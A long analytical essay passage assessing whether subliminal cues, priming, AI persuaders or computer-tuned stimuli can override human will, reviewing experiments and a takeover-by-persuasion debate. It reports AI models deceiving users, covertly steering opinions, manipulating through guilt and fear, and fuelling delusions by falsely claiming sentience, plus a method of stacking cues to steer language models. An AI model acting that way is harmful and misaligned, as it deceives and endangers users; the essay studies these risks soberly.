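Trappey's exact figure may be unreliable. It depends heavily on his removal of two results, both of which counted against subliminal advertising. His total sample of 3,565 also seems to count some people repeatedly, since one study's 425 participants appear four times and another's 106 appear ten times. He also lists one result as significant support for subliminal advertising but gives it a negative sign. If that sign is a mistake, the split would be closer to 55 against 45. None of these corrections would make the estimated effect large.

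### The dispute over behavioural priming

Some psychologists have claimed much larger effects for cues that people can see but don't think about. In 1996 John Bargh and colleagues had participants unscramble sentences containing words about old age. These participants then walked more slowly than others. In another study, people who had been thinking about professors did 13 per cent better on a trivia test than people who had been thinking about football hooligans. If such cues steer behaviour, anyone who controls our surroundings has considerable influence over us.

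The walking study has not held up. By 2012, eight articles had reported 12 studies of the idea behind it. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) calculates that, based on those studies combined, the next one could be expected to find an effect size (*d*) anywhere from -0.1 to 1.0, so a failed replication that year was not very surprising. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman asked for new and stronger evidence, which Bargh never provided, and large independent replications have since failed.

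Defenders of priming rely on the literature as a whole. In *Priming Behavior*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023) combined 862 effects from 351 studies and found an average *d* of 0.37. With an effect of that size, the average person who got the cue would score higher than about 64 per cent of those who didn't. The average effect was about as large for subliminal cues (0.41) as for visible ones (0.36). Dai, Yang and colleagues concluded that priming is real.

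The main worry is that researchers and journals may have published the successes and left the failures in a drawer. Dai and colleagues tried several ways of correcting for this, and the results vary a great deal:

| Estimate | Average effect (*d*) |
|---|---|
| All effects, no correction | 0.37 |
| Unpublished reports only | 0.26 |
| Assuming journals strongly prefer significant results in either direction | 0.27 |
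| Assuming journals strongly prefer significant results in the expected direction | 0.03 |
| Another method, assuming extreme bias towards significant results in either direction | 0.14 |
| Studies whose researchers registered their plans in advance | 0.02 |

Dai and colleagues preferred to assume publication bias in both directions, because the literature contains negative effects as well as positive ones. This has some support, since Replication Index itself says that psychologists published several failed replications of the walking study as discoveries about when the effect occurs. But priming researchers usually predict a direction, so it would be odd if journals had published results in the opposite direction just as readily.

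Most of this argument doesn't apply to the preregistered studies, because researchers who commit to a plan in advance have fewer ways to make a disappointing result look better. Dai and colleagues object that there were only 13 such effects, mostly from replications, and that failed replications may be easier to publish than successful ones. Thirteen is a small sample, but having so few preregistered effects out of 862 is also a weakness of the literature.

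Replication Index's *Priming*, a long critique, examines the meta-analysis point by point. Its best objection is that an average above zero doesn't predict the next experiment's result. Dai and colleagues themselves estimate that true effects average 0.37, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.4. If they follow a bell curve, about one new study in six would be testing an effect that is actually zero or negative. *Priming* also asks for a single procedure that reliably primes people, which the meta-analysis doesn't identify.

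It also objects that about 84 per cent of the effects came from visible rather than subliminal cues, and that only 38 per cent came from studies that questioned participants carefully about what they had noticed. A visible cue can influence people in ordinary ways. Someone who sees the word "achieve" may decide to try harder, or may guess what the experimenter wants, as Orne's volunteers did.

The strongest evidence in this dispute comes from attempts to repeat particular studies as exactly as possible. Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, found 70 such attempts, covering 49 findings:

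| Who repeated the study | Attempts | Significant effect in the original direction | Average effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams with at least one of the original authors | 18 | 12 | 0.40 |
| Independent teams | 52 | 0 | 0.002 |

Bias among researchers with a reputation to protect is at least as good an explanation for their priming results as special skill in producing a delicate effect, until defenders of priming can explain what those researchers do differently so that others can do it too. An influence that works only in its discoverer's laboratory also isn't much use to anyone who wants to control strangers. Mac Giolla and colleagues conclude that the burden of proof is back on those who believe in social priming, and the numbers support this. Their conclusion doesn't extend to the finding that a hidden "cat" speeds up responses to "dog", which is a different and much better established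 effect.

Dai and colleagues also looked at experiments that made the behaviour being studied less attractive to participants. For cues about a behaviour, such as the word "achieve", this changed the estimated effect size from 0.38 to -0.45, so people moved away from what the cue suggested. Few studies had tried this, and the estimate is rough. But even on Dai and colleagues' reading of the evidence, which is the most favourable to priming, people still seem able to refuse a cue that goes against what they want.

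### The European ban

European law treats subliminal messages as a greater threat than the experiments suggest they are. The EU has long banned subliminal techniques in television and other audiovisual advertising. Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act, quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, now also bans AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness", or manipulative or deceptive techniques. This ban applies only if the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

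The Act doesn't define a subliminal technique, but the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) try to. One of their examples, which resembles what Vicary described, is an AI system that flashes images or text during a video. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* reports that these appear too quickly for the conscious mind to register while "still being capable of influencing ...".

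That assumption is defensible if read narrowly, since a hidden logo can speed up a response and might occasionally sway a thirsty shopper. But the guidelines also say that subliminal techniques can influence decisions by bypassing a person's rational defences. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an explanatory note in the Act goes further, extending the ban to cases where people know that a technique is subliminal and still cannot resist it. Nobody has demonstrated such a technique with flashed words or images, and in the 2013 experiments a warning weakened the effect.

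Legislators can ban subliminal messages without waiting for proof of harm, and honest companies lose little from such a ban. The ban is also broad enough to cover newer methods, such as images altered by computer to shift people's judgements. The risk is that regulators will look for hidden frames in videos and neglect deception, which the same article also bans and which has a much longer record of working.

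## What AI persuaders and computer-optimised stimuli have achieved

Hypnotists who believed in override could always blame a failure on the hypnotist's lack of skill. That excuse is easier to test with AI models, which now beat the most skilled persuaders researchers have recruited to compete with them. Computers can also search for images and patterns of reward that no human persuader would think of. These are closer to the adversarial inputs that people worry about.

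### Contests with expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and human persuaders try to change the minds of 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

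The researchers sought out skilled human persuaders and gave the debaters among them a good deal of help. They held a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the best tenth to compete. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, had three weeks' notice, were paid for about eight hours of research, and could win up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The last group consisted of 19 professional canvassers, who had typically had about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

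| Persuader | Average shift in agreement (points out of 100) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say, not from a secret technique. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, and the number of factual claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

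The AI also raised more money. After a conversation about Save the Children, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the average gift rose by about 7 pence when people talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, and by 21 pence when they talked to the AI.

When the researchers contacted people again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

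These are large effects for a 15-minute conversation, and they would matter in an election, but they are far from overriding anyone's will. A shift of 13 points takes someone from mildly against a proposal to mildly for it. Of the people who began by opposing a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group, so about half still did not support it. And few people, on reflection, would refuse to give a children's charity 21 pence they had just received.

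### What makes AI persuasive

Earlier experiments had already suggested that the amount of information affects how persuasive an AI is. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They varied the models, their training and their instructions, and measured how many more points people's opinions moved as a result.

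| Change to the AI | Extra shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one of similar size | 3.5 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
| Information about the person it is talking to | 0.4 |

None of the personalisation methods the researchers used added more than one point. This counts against the idea that each mind has its own password, which a machine could find with enough information about the person. But the AI had only people's opinions, their reasons for them and some basic facts such as age and party, which is far less than a company has after reading someone's messages for years.

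The researchers also estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive settings they had tried would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. This is the largest effect on opinion in any of these experiments. The AI would achieve it by making about 22 factual claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate.

People are supposed to change their minds when they hear new facts and arguments, but they don't seem to check them. In the 2026 contests, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relationship to whether people felt they had heard lies. If someone supports a policy because of seven false claims that they had no time to question, the AI has partly deceived them. But falsehood doesn't seem to be what makes AI persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make up information, it made more false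 claims but persuaded people no better.

Getting people to act is different from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, using their own names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, talking to an AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. The effect was largest, at 23.7 points, when the AI could choose among many techniques, such as stirring up emotion, getting people to commit to small steps, and helping them plan when and how to act. Giving people facts about the issue, which worked well for changing opinions, had the smallest effect, at 16.2 points.

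The 20-point rise in signatures came mainly from people who had supported the petition before the conversation began. It looks more like control over behaviour than a change on an opinion scale does, but the AI got these people to do something they already approved of, much as the hidden brand name seemed to work only on people who were already thirsty. Signing also took little effort, and the researchers had paid everyone to take part.

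All these figures are averages, so a shift of 13 points doesn't mean that everyone moved by 13. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked 84 people for their opinion after every message from an AI persuader. The opinions of 44 barely changed. The other 40 moved a long way early in the conversation and then drifted partly back. The sample is small, but this result is the opposite of what one would expect from an input that works on nearly everyone.

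### Manipulation and hidden persuasion

A sceptic could object that these AIs mostly argued fairly openly, and that nobody expects open argument to override anyone's will. Google DeepMind tested a less honest approach in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which defines manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, or exploits weaknesses in it. The 10,101 participants, in Britain, the United States and India, considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements.

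About a third of them read cards that favoured one side. Another third talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of winning them over but had instructions not to deceive them. For the rest, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as guilt, fear, false promises and false urgency. The researchers published how many people did what, which gives these percentages:

| Outcome | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
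|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Switched to the other fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Switched to the other supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Offered money to a campaign group | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Invested some of a bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Gave up some of a bonus for a supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The first three rows include only people who initially held the opposing view. The AI was much better than the cards at changing minds about investments, and also better at changing them about policies. It had far less effect on what people did with their money, and only the effect on investing was statistically significant.

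Manipulation added little to the model's persuasiveness, except in conversations about supplements. In the policy conversations, the model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30 per cent of its replies when told to, and in 9 per cent when it only had a hidden goal, but it changed about as many minds either way. People were also less likely to change their minds in conversations where the AI appealed to fear or guilt. That doesn't prove that these appeals backfire, because the AI may have used them when someone was already resisting.

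Like Orne's experiments, this one could not test for an override. The funds and supplements were imaginary, and people risked only a small bonus. Someone who puts a spare pound into a risky fund after a chat hasn't done anything they would have refused to do. The results do, however, count against the idea that tactics which bypass reason are far more powerful than ordinary arguments.

An AI could also hide that it is trying to persuade. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the newest and most realistic of these experiments. The researchers built their own general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly told it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally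 over the next eight weeks. Other users had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view.

The researchers then calculated how people would vote on a payment of $1,500 a month. The open conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted it by about 1 point, which could easily be chance. A more sensitive three-question measure did detect a small effect from the hidden persuasion.

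One reason is that the chatbot found an opportunity to raise basic income in only about 3 per cent of conversations, and four in ten of the users it was supposed to persuade never heard about it. But even when the researchers allowed for this, the estimated effect on people who did receive the arguments was only about a fifth as large as that of the open conversation. A passing remark has to be short to go unnoticed, and this one typically ran to 54 words, compared with 212 words about basic income in the open conversation. Subliminal messages are limited in the same way, because they have to be even shorter to go unnoticed.

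Users also rated the altered chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. A company could make its chatbot argue harder, but then more people would notice the bias. It could also influence people on hundreds of subjects at once, which this experiment did not test, and a shift of a single point can decide a close election.

Warnings also seem to help against open persuasion, much as they did against hidden brand names. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), Reed Orchinik and David Rand showed some people a general warning before they talked to an AI that was trying to change their views, and showed others no warning. The warning gave some protection.

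### Stimuli tuned by computer

An AI persuader uses words that people can understand and reject, but an adversarial input would not have to. The experiments that have come closest to such an input used simple games and altered photographs.

Nobody has the weights of a human brain, so Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built a substitute in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They trained a neural network on records of 484 people playing a game to predict what a player would do next. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer this artificial player, and used it on real people only after that training.

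In the game, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling face if they won a reward or a sad face if they didn't. The adversary set in advance which choices would win, with the goal of making people prefer one of the squares. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't simply give the favoured one more. Instead, it rewarded the favoured square early, until people had settled on it, and then placed the other square's rewards on turns when people were unlikely to choose it. The 157 people who played against it chose the favoured square 70 per cent of the time.

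The adversary had less success with a test of self-control, in which people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. By choosing when the rare shapes appeared, the adversary raised the average number of mistakes from 9.5 to 11.7 in 350 trials. In a third game, people could invest money with the adversary, which decided how much to pay back. It repaid generously at first, then kept more and more, and ended up with more money than a partner who repaid at random. When the researchers gave another version the goal of making the outcome fair, it achieved that too.

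These results weaken one of the sceptics' objections. Nobody could reset the players or inspect their brains, but a model built from other people's choices was a good enough substitute. The quality of the model mattered, though. In simulation, an adversary trained against a standard learning formula got the human-like player to choose the favoured square only 58 per cent of the time.

Other researchers have since used the first game. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* describes a competition in which 3,521 people each made 100 choices against one of several algorithms, again with 25 rewards on each side. One algorithm rewarded people in a regular sequence, at slowly widening intervals, as long as they chose the favoured side, and interrupted the sequence when they chose the other. It relied on people's attraction to patterns, which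 a designer can exploit without modelling an individual brain.

None of this required anyone to act against their will. The players wanted rewards and had no reason to care which square produced them. The adversary controlled everything the players could learn about the game, so they made sensible guesses from misleading experience. A person who strongly objected to the left-hand square could have avoided it for all 100 turns.

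The photographs come closer to the original idea of an adversarial example. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) altered pictures so that artificial networks would misclassify them, and tested whether the alterations also affected people. In one experiment, participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side. The researchers had altered one to make networks more likely to label it "cat" and the other to make them more likely to label it "truck", although the photograph showed neither. They asked participants which looked more like a cat.

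People could look for as long as they liked, and their choice matched the networks' about 56 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Two similar experiments gave about 54 and 56 per cent. Larger alterations had a stronger effect, but even the largest changed no pixel by more than 16 steps on a scale of 255. The influence is real and rather surprising, because people had no obvious reason to prefer either picture and the researchers had designed the alterations to fool machines.

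The effect is also very weak. A network shown such a picture may label an elephant a clock with high confidence, whereas people still see the elephant, and their answers shift only slightly when they are forced to answer an odd question about it. The researchers had to set a choice that the photograph's real content couldn't help with, because otherwise people would have relied on that content. Judging which of two pictures looks more like a cat is also very different from acting on that judgement.

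### Images that cause seizures

Flashing images can cause seizures in some people whether they consent or not. In December 1997 an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* flashed red and blue about twelve times a second on Japanese television, and ambulances took nearly 700 viewers to hospital, most of them children. Many had never had a seizure before. In 2016 a man sent a flashing image on Twitter to the journalist Kurt Eichenwald, who has epilepsy, with a message saying that he deserved a seizure. Eichenwald had a seizure when he looked at the image.

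Willpower or scepticism would not reliably have protected these people, so an image can sometimes bypass a person's will. But only about one person in 4,000 has photosensitive epilepsy. People lose control of their bodies during a major seizure, but the image doesn't let anyone else control what they do.

### Delusions after long chatbot conversations

The experiments with AI persuaders lasted from a few minutes to eight weeks, and the participants were mostly well and had other demands on their time. But the most alarming reports concern people who talked to a chatbot for hours a day, often about one absorbing idea, and came to believe they had made a historic discovery or that the machine was conscious and loved them. Some lost jobs or marriages, and some died by suicide.

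In their 2026 study *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Jared Moore and his colleagues collected 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group, and others had appeared in news stories. The users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of their messages, and the chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2 per cent of theirs. Declarations of romantic interest and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations.

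As people became ill, the chatbots made false statements about themselves that would encourage a delusion. This somewhat resembles the case of Palle Hardrup and his guardian spirit, but Nielsen wanted money from Hardrup and steered him towards providing it. A chatbot that agrees with whatever its user suggests is following the user at least as much as leading them, so it is a poor example of one mind controlling another, though that may not make it any less dangerous.

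Such cases seem to be rare as a share of all use. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or some 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and found that fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. OpenAI counted signs of illness whatever their cause, and Sharma and colleagues could judge what a conversation might do but usually not what happened to the user, so neither figure shows how many people a chatbot made ill.

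Psychosis and mania were common long before chatbots, and chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, so many people will become ill while using one. The illness may also lead to the long conversations. A person at the start of a manic episode sleeps little, has grand ideas and wants to talk about them all night, and a chatbot will reply at any hour. For that person, the long conversation could be an early symptom, could make the illness worse, or both.

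The 19 chat logs can't distinguish between these possibilities, because the researchers chose people who had come to harm and had no comparison group of people who talked just as long and stayed well. The usual solution is a randomised experiment, but assigning people to weeks of flattery from a chatbot would be unethical if the researchers seriously expected it to cause delusions.

Milder experiments are possible but may miss the most important effects. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had 616 people talk aloud with an AI about the merits of feminism. The AI flattered or accommodated nearly everyone, which affected how people experienced the conversation but was not associated with any change in their opinions. This is mildly reassuring about a single conversation, but we can infer little from it about someone who is isolated and short of sleep, and who has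 spent three months talking with an AI that calls them a genius.

Changes to chatbots might provide better evidence. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. Researchers could check whether psychiatric admissions rise after such changes, which reach millions of people at once, whatever their state of mind. A few days is probably too short to show much, but a change that lasted several months could help separate people a chatbot made ill from those who would have become ill anyway.

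## Whether the limits would hold against a much smarter persuader

Some writers on AI accept that hypnosis and subliminal messages have not overridden anyone's will, but think this shows only what human persuaders could do, and that we can learn little from it about human minds. One of them compares inferring a limit from this record to a philosopher in Athens guessing from the local winters how cold anything can get. The philosopher might have guessed about 4°C, and would have been wrong by more than 250 degrees.

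The contests between AI and expert persuaders suggest that the best human persuader is not the upper limit. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how persuasive each of 275 people was, and none beat the AI. Even the best, a coached debater, scored four points below it. But some activities have a low ceiling. In noughts and crosses, for example, a careful child can force a draw against any machine. To judge how much better a smarter persuader could do, we have to ask what caused each observed limit.

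| Where the limit lies | What the experiments and cases found | Would more intelligence remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The target | People judge a request by its setting and keep track of reality | Only by faking the setting, which is deception |
| The persuader | Hypnotists knew little about each person and had few tries | Much of it, for common choices |
| The channel | A masked word carries little, and its effect fades | No, but a persuader can use other channels |
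| The missing experiment | Nobody could ethically test real harm | It limits what we know, not what persuaders can do |

### What people notice about a request

The Sydney students trusted the university to keep everyone safe, Janet's patient woke up when told to undress, and most of Fisher's subjects stopped scratching their ears once they thought the experiment was over. All these people were working out what kind of situation they were in, and a cleverer hypnotist would not have prevented that.

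If people decide what to do by asking what situation they are in, a cleverer persuader could strongly influence their decisions by controlling how the situation looks. The scammers who robbed Arup did this with fake video of the victim's colleagues. A much more capable AI could fake a supervisor, a police officer and a news report that all supported the same story, and keep that story consistent for months. This would be very dangerous, but it would be deception, and the victims would still refuse if they learned the truth.

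An override would need something that works even when people understand the situation. One reason to doubt that this is possible comes from a reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a forum essay arguing that an AI could gain power with only modestly superhuman persuasion. The reader points out that persuading others has helped people to reproduce for a very long time, so evolution has probably optimised the human mind for it much more than for mathematics. The same reasoning applies to resisting persuasion, because if any smooth talker could take control of people, those who were easy to control would have suffered greatly.

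This is a good argument against tricks that people have always used on each other, but it hardly applies to inputs our ancestors never met, such as the flashing *Pokémon* episode. A machine might find other such inputs, though the known ones make people ill and don't make them obey.

### Learning what works on one person

An AI could have far more information about a person than hypnotists usually had about their subjects. *my brush with superhuman persuasion*, a LessWrong post, argues that AI can learn everyone's "deepest secrets, fears, and desires" and work out what will make them give in. Personal information added very little to AI persuasion in the British experiments, but those models had no access to anyone's secrets.

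Even a persuader who knows someone's secrets also has to learn what will work on them, by trying something, seeing what happens and adjusting. Trappey estimated that subliminal advertising has a small effect, a gap of about six percentage points between people who get the cue and people who don't. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect that small, a persuader would have to test about 2,300 people, half of them with the cue. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run that test in an afternoon.

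Suppose the persuader wants to know what works on one particular clerk, who has the key to a safe. Testing a single cue would take about 2,300 choices by the clerk, who would get bored or suspicious long before the end. The choice that matters, whether to open the safe for a stranger, may come up only once.

Even for a simple game, Dezfouli and colleagues judged it unfeasible to train their adversary on live people, who respond slowly and would have had to play far too many rounds. They trained it on an artificial player instead. That player chose the favoured square 76.4 per cent of the time, against 70 per cent for real people, so the adversary lost fairly little of its effectiveness when it faced real people.

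Models that simulate people are also becoming more general. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a survey of AI in science, describes Centaur, a 2025 model intended to predict human behaviour in any task that can be put into words. Researchers can use such a model to try out an experiment before they run it on people. A persuader with an accurate simulation of the clerk could likewise test a million approaches in private, then use only the best one on the real clerk. In *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, Wojtowicz analyses mathematically why persuasion takes people so much labour. If the labour of finding the right message is what has held persuaders back, a machine has a large advantage.

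The forum user trevor1 proposed that a superintelligence could find 50 to 200 words that would convince more than 30 per cent of people that wild animal welfare is really important, and make them see their own society as deranged. One reader replied that a standard message couldn't do much better than the most influential tweets, but that a message written for one person might even drive them to suicide. Another answered that any computer has limited time to search and "an unavoidably imperfect model of the target person", and thought such persuasion might work on some highly suggestible people but not on most.

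The sceptical reader has the better argument, because a simulation is least reliable where the persuader most needs it. Dezfouli and colleagues trained their artificial player on people playing the same game, and they warn that the method depends on people behaving much the same once the adversary is involved. A simulation of the clerk would be based on shopping, emails and small talk, which contain nothing about how the clerk responds to being talked into a robbery. Searching through a million approaches makes this worse, because the approach that looks most effective in the simulation may well be the one that the simulation gets most wrong.

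More intelligence should therefore remove much of this limit for choices that millions of people make every day. It helps less with a rare and serious choice by one person, because neither that person nor anyone like them has supplied data about such a choice.

### Chess with half the pieces

The chess program that loses with half its pieces shows that results depend on what a player can see and do, as well as on how well it thinks. But a strong player can give a weak one a knight and still win, so intelligence can make up for some missing resources. The outcome for an AI that can only communicate therefore depends on how much it lacks as a result.

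A masked word gives a persuader almost nothing to work with. No amount of intelligence will fit an argument into 50 milliseconds, so a smart persuader would choose ordinary conversation. How much the persuader can say matters there too. The AI in the 2026 contests lost its whole lead over the coached debaters when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did. This is good evidence for the chess argument, though a model much smarter than today's might have kept some of the lead.

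Information passes very slowly in the other direction, from the person to the persuader. The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister estimated that in typing, speaking, memorising digits and many other activities, people process only about 10 bits of information per second, although their senses take in about a billion. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, which discusses their estimate, also gives an upper bound for what a brain can store, based on about 100 trillion connections of about five bits each. At 10 bits per second, an hour of typing conveys 36,000 bits, and typing out the contents of a full brain would take about 1.6 million years, so a persuader could not obtain the brain's equivalent of a neural network's weights through conversation.

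However, *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the 10-bit figure counts only information that changes the outcome of the task. When someone types, their choice of key counts, but how hard they press it or whether they blink between keystrokes does not. A persuader with a camera could learn something from the blinks. It also doesn't need a copy of the whole brain, just as a good poker player can spot a bluff without one.

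An AI could also gain human allies. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes a scenario in which it backs several ambitious people and puts more effort into those who make progress. It could also earn money and pay people. This would make it far more powerful than an AI that could only talk, but because it would be relying on bribes and allies, its success would not show that words can override anyone's will.

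### Whether many weak cues add up

A single hidden cue has a small effect on people, if any. A much smarter persuader might find hundreds of these cues and use them together to push someone in one direction. Boix-Adsera and Tessler showed that combining cues this way works on language models (*Model Hypnosis*, August 2026).

In one test, researchers gave the model Qwen3-8B a six-sentence story about a walk, then asked it whether it is right to cause one harm if it prevents five greater harms. The story had nothing to do with the question. They wrote several versions of each sentence that kept its meaning, tried random combinations, and estimated how much each version pushed the answer towards yes or no. Then they combined the versions that pushed towards yes. The probability that the model answered yes rose from 6 per cent to 99.93 per cent.

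They found that the effects roughly add up on a scale called log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other:

log-odds of yes = baseline + effect of sentence 1 + effect of sentence 2 + …

Adding on this scale multiplies the odds. In the walking story, the odds of a yes rose from about 0.06 to about 1,400, so each new sentence multiplied them by a little over five on average. That is more than a tiny effect, but a human reader would see only a slightly awkward story.

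The researchers got similar results with lists of animals, spelling mistakes and technical metadata. Across 16 models, adding up the separate effects typically explained about three-quarters of the variation in answers to new prompts. Models that reason before answering were also vulnerable. Gemini 3 Flash preferred the number 5 to 7 either 1 per cent or 99 per cent of the time, depending on which ten animals came before the question. Cues chosen for one model, especially animal lists, often pushed other models in the same direction. A persuader might therefore be able to find cues that work on a stand-in and use them on somebody else. Similarly, the altered photographs of Veerabadran and colleagues fooled machines and slightly swayed people.

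If cues added up in this way in people, even Trappey's small effect would be worrying. A cue that strong multiplies the odds by about 1.26, so 19 of them together would raise someone's chance of choosing a brand from 10 per cent to 90 per cent. Overcoming a firm refusal would take more cues. Someone with a one-in-a-million chance of doing what the persuader wanted would need about 59 of them just to reach an even chance.

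There is a mathematical argument against strong effects of this kind, which Tosh, Greengard and colleagues (2021), in *The piranha problem*, illustrate with the study in which words about old age supposedly made people walk 13 per cent more slowly. If such words can do that, then presumably so can many other trivial things, such as the weather or a ringing phone. Suppose there are 100 of them, each independent and present half the time. On a logarithmic scale, a person's walking speed would then typically vary by

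0.5 × √100 × ln(1.13) ≈ 0.61

which means that chance alone would routinely make people walk 1.8 times as fast or as slowly as usual. Since that doesn't happen, most of these effects must be much smaller, or there must be few of them, or they must interfere with each other. Big effects are like piranhas in a tank, where a large number can't coexist for long.

The same argument doesn't rule out small effects. If each of the 100 cues changed walking speed by only 1 per cent, chance would typically vary it by about 5 per cent, and nobody would notice. But a persuader would choose the cues, and with all 100 present, a person would walk 2.7 times as fast as with none. Everyday life therefore can't show that deliberately combined cues are harmless, because random cues mostly cancel out. Tosh and colleagues also prove that if independent causes each have a correlation of at least *τ* with an outcome,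 there can be no more than 1/*τ*² of them. For Trappey's correlation of 0.0585, that allows about 292, far more than the 59 in the example.

There are better reasons to doubt that the result carries over to people. The Lipton Ice experiment flashed the name 25 times, and people played the self-help tapes for a month, so the weak effects in those studies already reflected many exposures. Repeating one cue may be different from combining many, though. Cues might also interfere with each other more in people than in models. A word that speeds someone up in one mood may slow them down in another, and then adding up the separate effects would give the wrong answer.

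Models are also easier to influence than people. Dolan (2026), in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, describes a game in which players paid to uncover hidden prizes. When the experimenters highlighted unhelpful information, people used it 57 per cent of the time and most models used it between 83 and 100 per cent of the time. People were susceptible too, accepting a preselected option 88 per cent of the time. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), the paper behind that report, calls models "hypersensitive" because people are already sensitive. Models that spent longer reasoning behaved more like people.

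Boix-Adsera and Tessler also had to search for the cues. They used 12,000 random prompts for most of their tests, and at least 2,500 for each commercial model, each time on a model with no memory of the last attempt. Their questions also had nothing at stake. When a model was already nearly certain of its answer, cues could shift the log-odds a good deal without changing what it usually said. Someone who is determined not to hurt a friend is similarly close to certain, so a cue could make them less determined without changing what they do.

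Researchers could test the idea on people quite safely. They could give tens of thousands of volunteers differently worded versions of a dull story, ask each to pick 5 or 7, and then check whether the combinations of wordings predicted to be strongest work on new volunteers. If the effects added up, that would be the best evidence so far that the old limits bind only human persuaders.

### The experiment nobody could run

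Researchers cannot ethically run the most important test, which is whether hypnosis can make people do real harm. The lack of this test would not stop a persuader, but it makes the recorded failures of hypnosis weaker evidence than they look.

People who fear a smarter persuader can point to Milgram's experiment, in which far more people than psychiatrists had predicted obeyed orders to do what looked like real harm. An AI with no scruples could run many more such experiments on its users without telling anyone.

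Sceptics can answer that criminals and spies weren't bound by ethics committees, yet left no clear case of an override. But none of them could have run millions of trials, which some methods might require. This gap in the evidence is a reason for both sides to be less confident, but it doesn't show that a method exists.

### Trust and long relationships

People in this history who did things they would normally have refused to do usually did so because of a trusted setting or a long relationship, and trance added little detectable effect. The Sydney students and Milgram's teachers trusted a scientist, and Orne found no well-documented hypnotic crime without a long and intense relationship.

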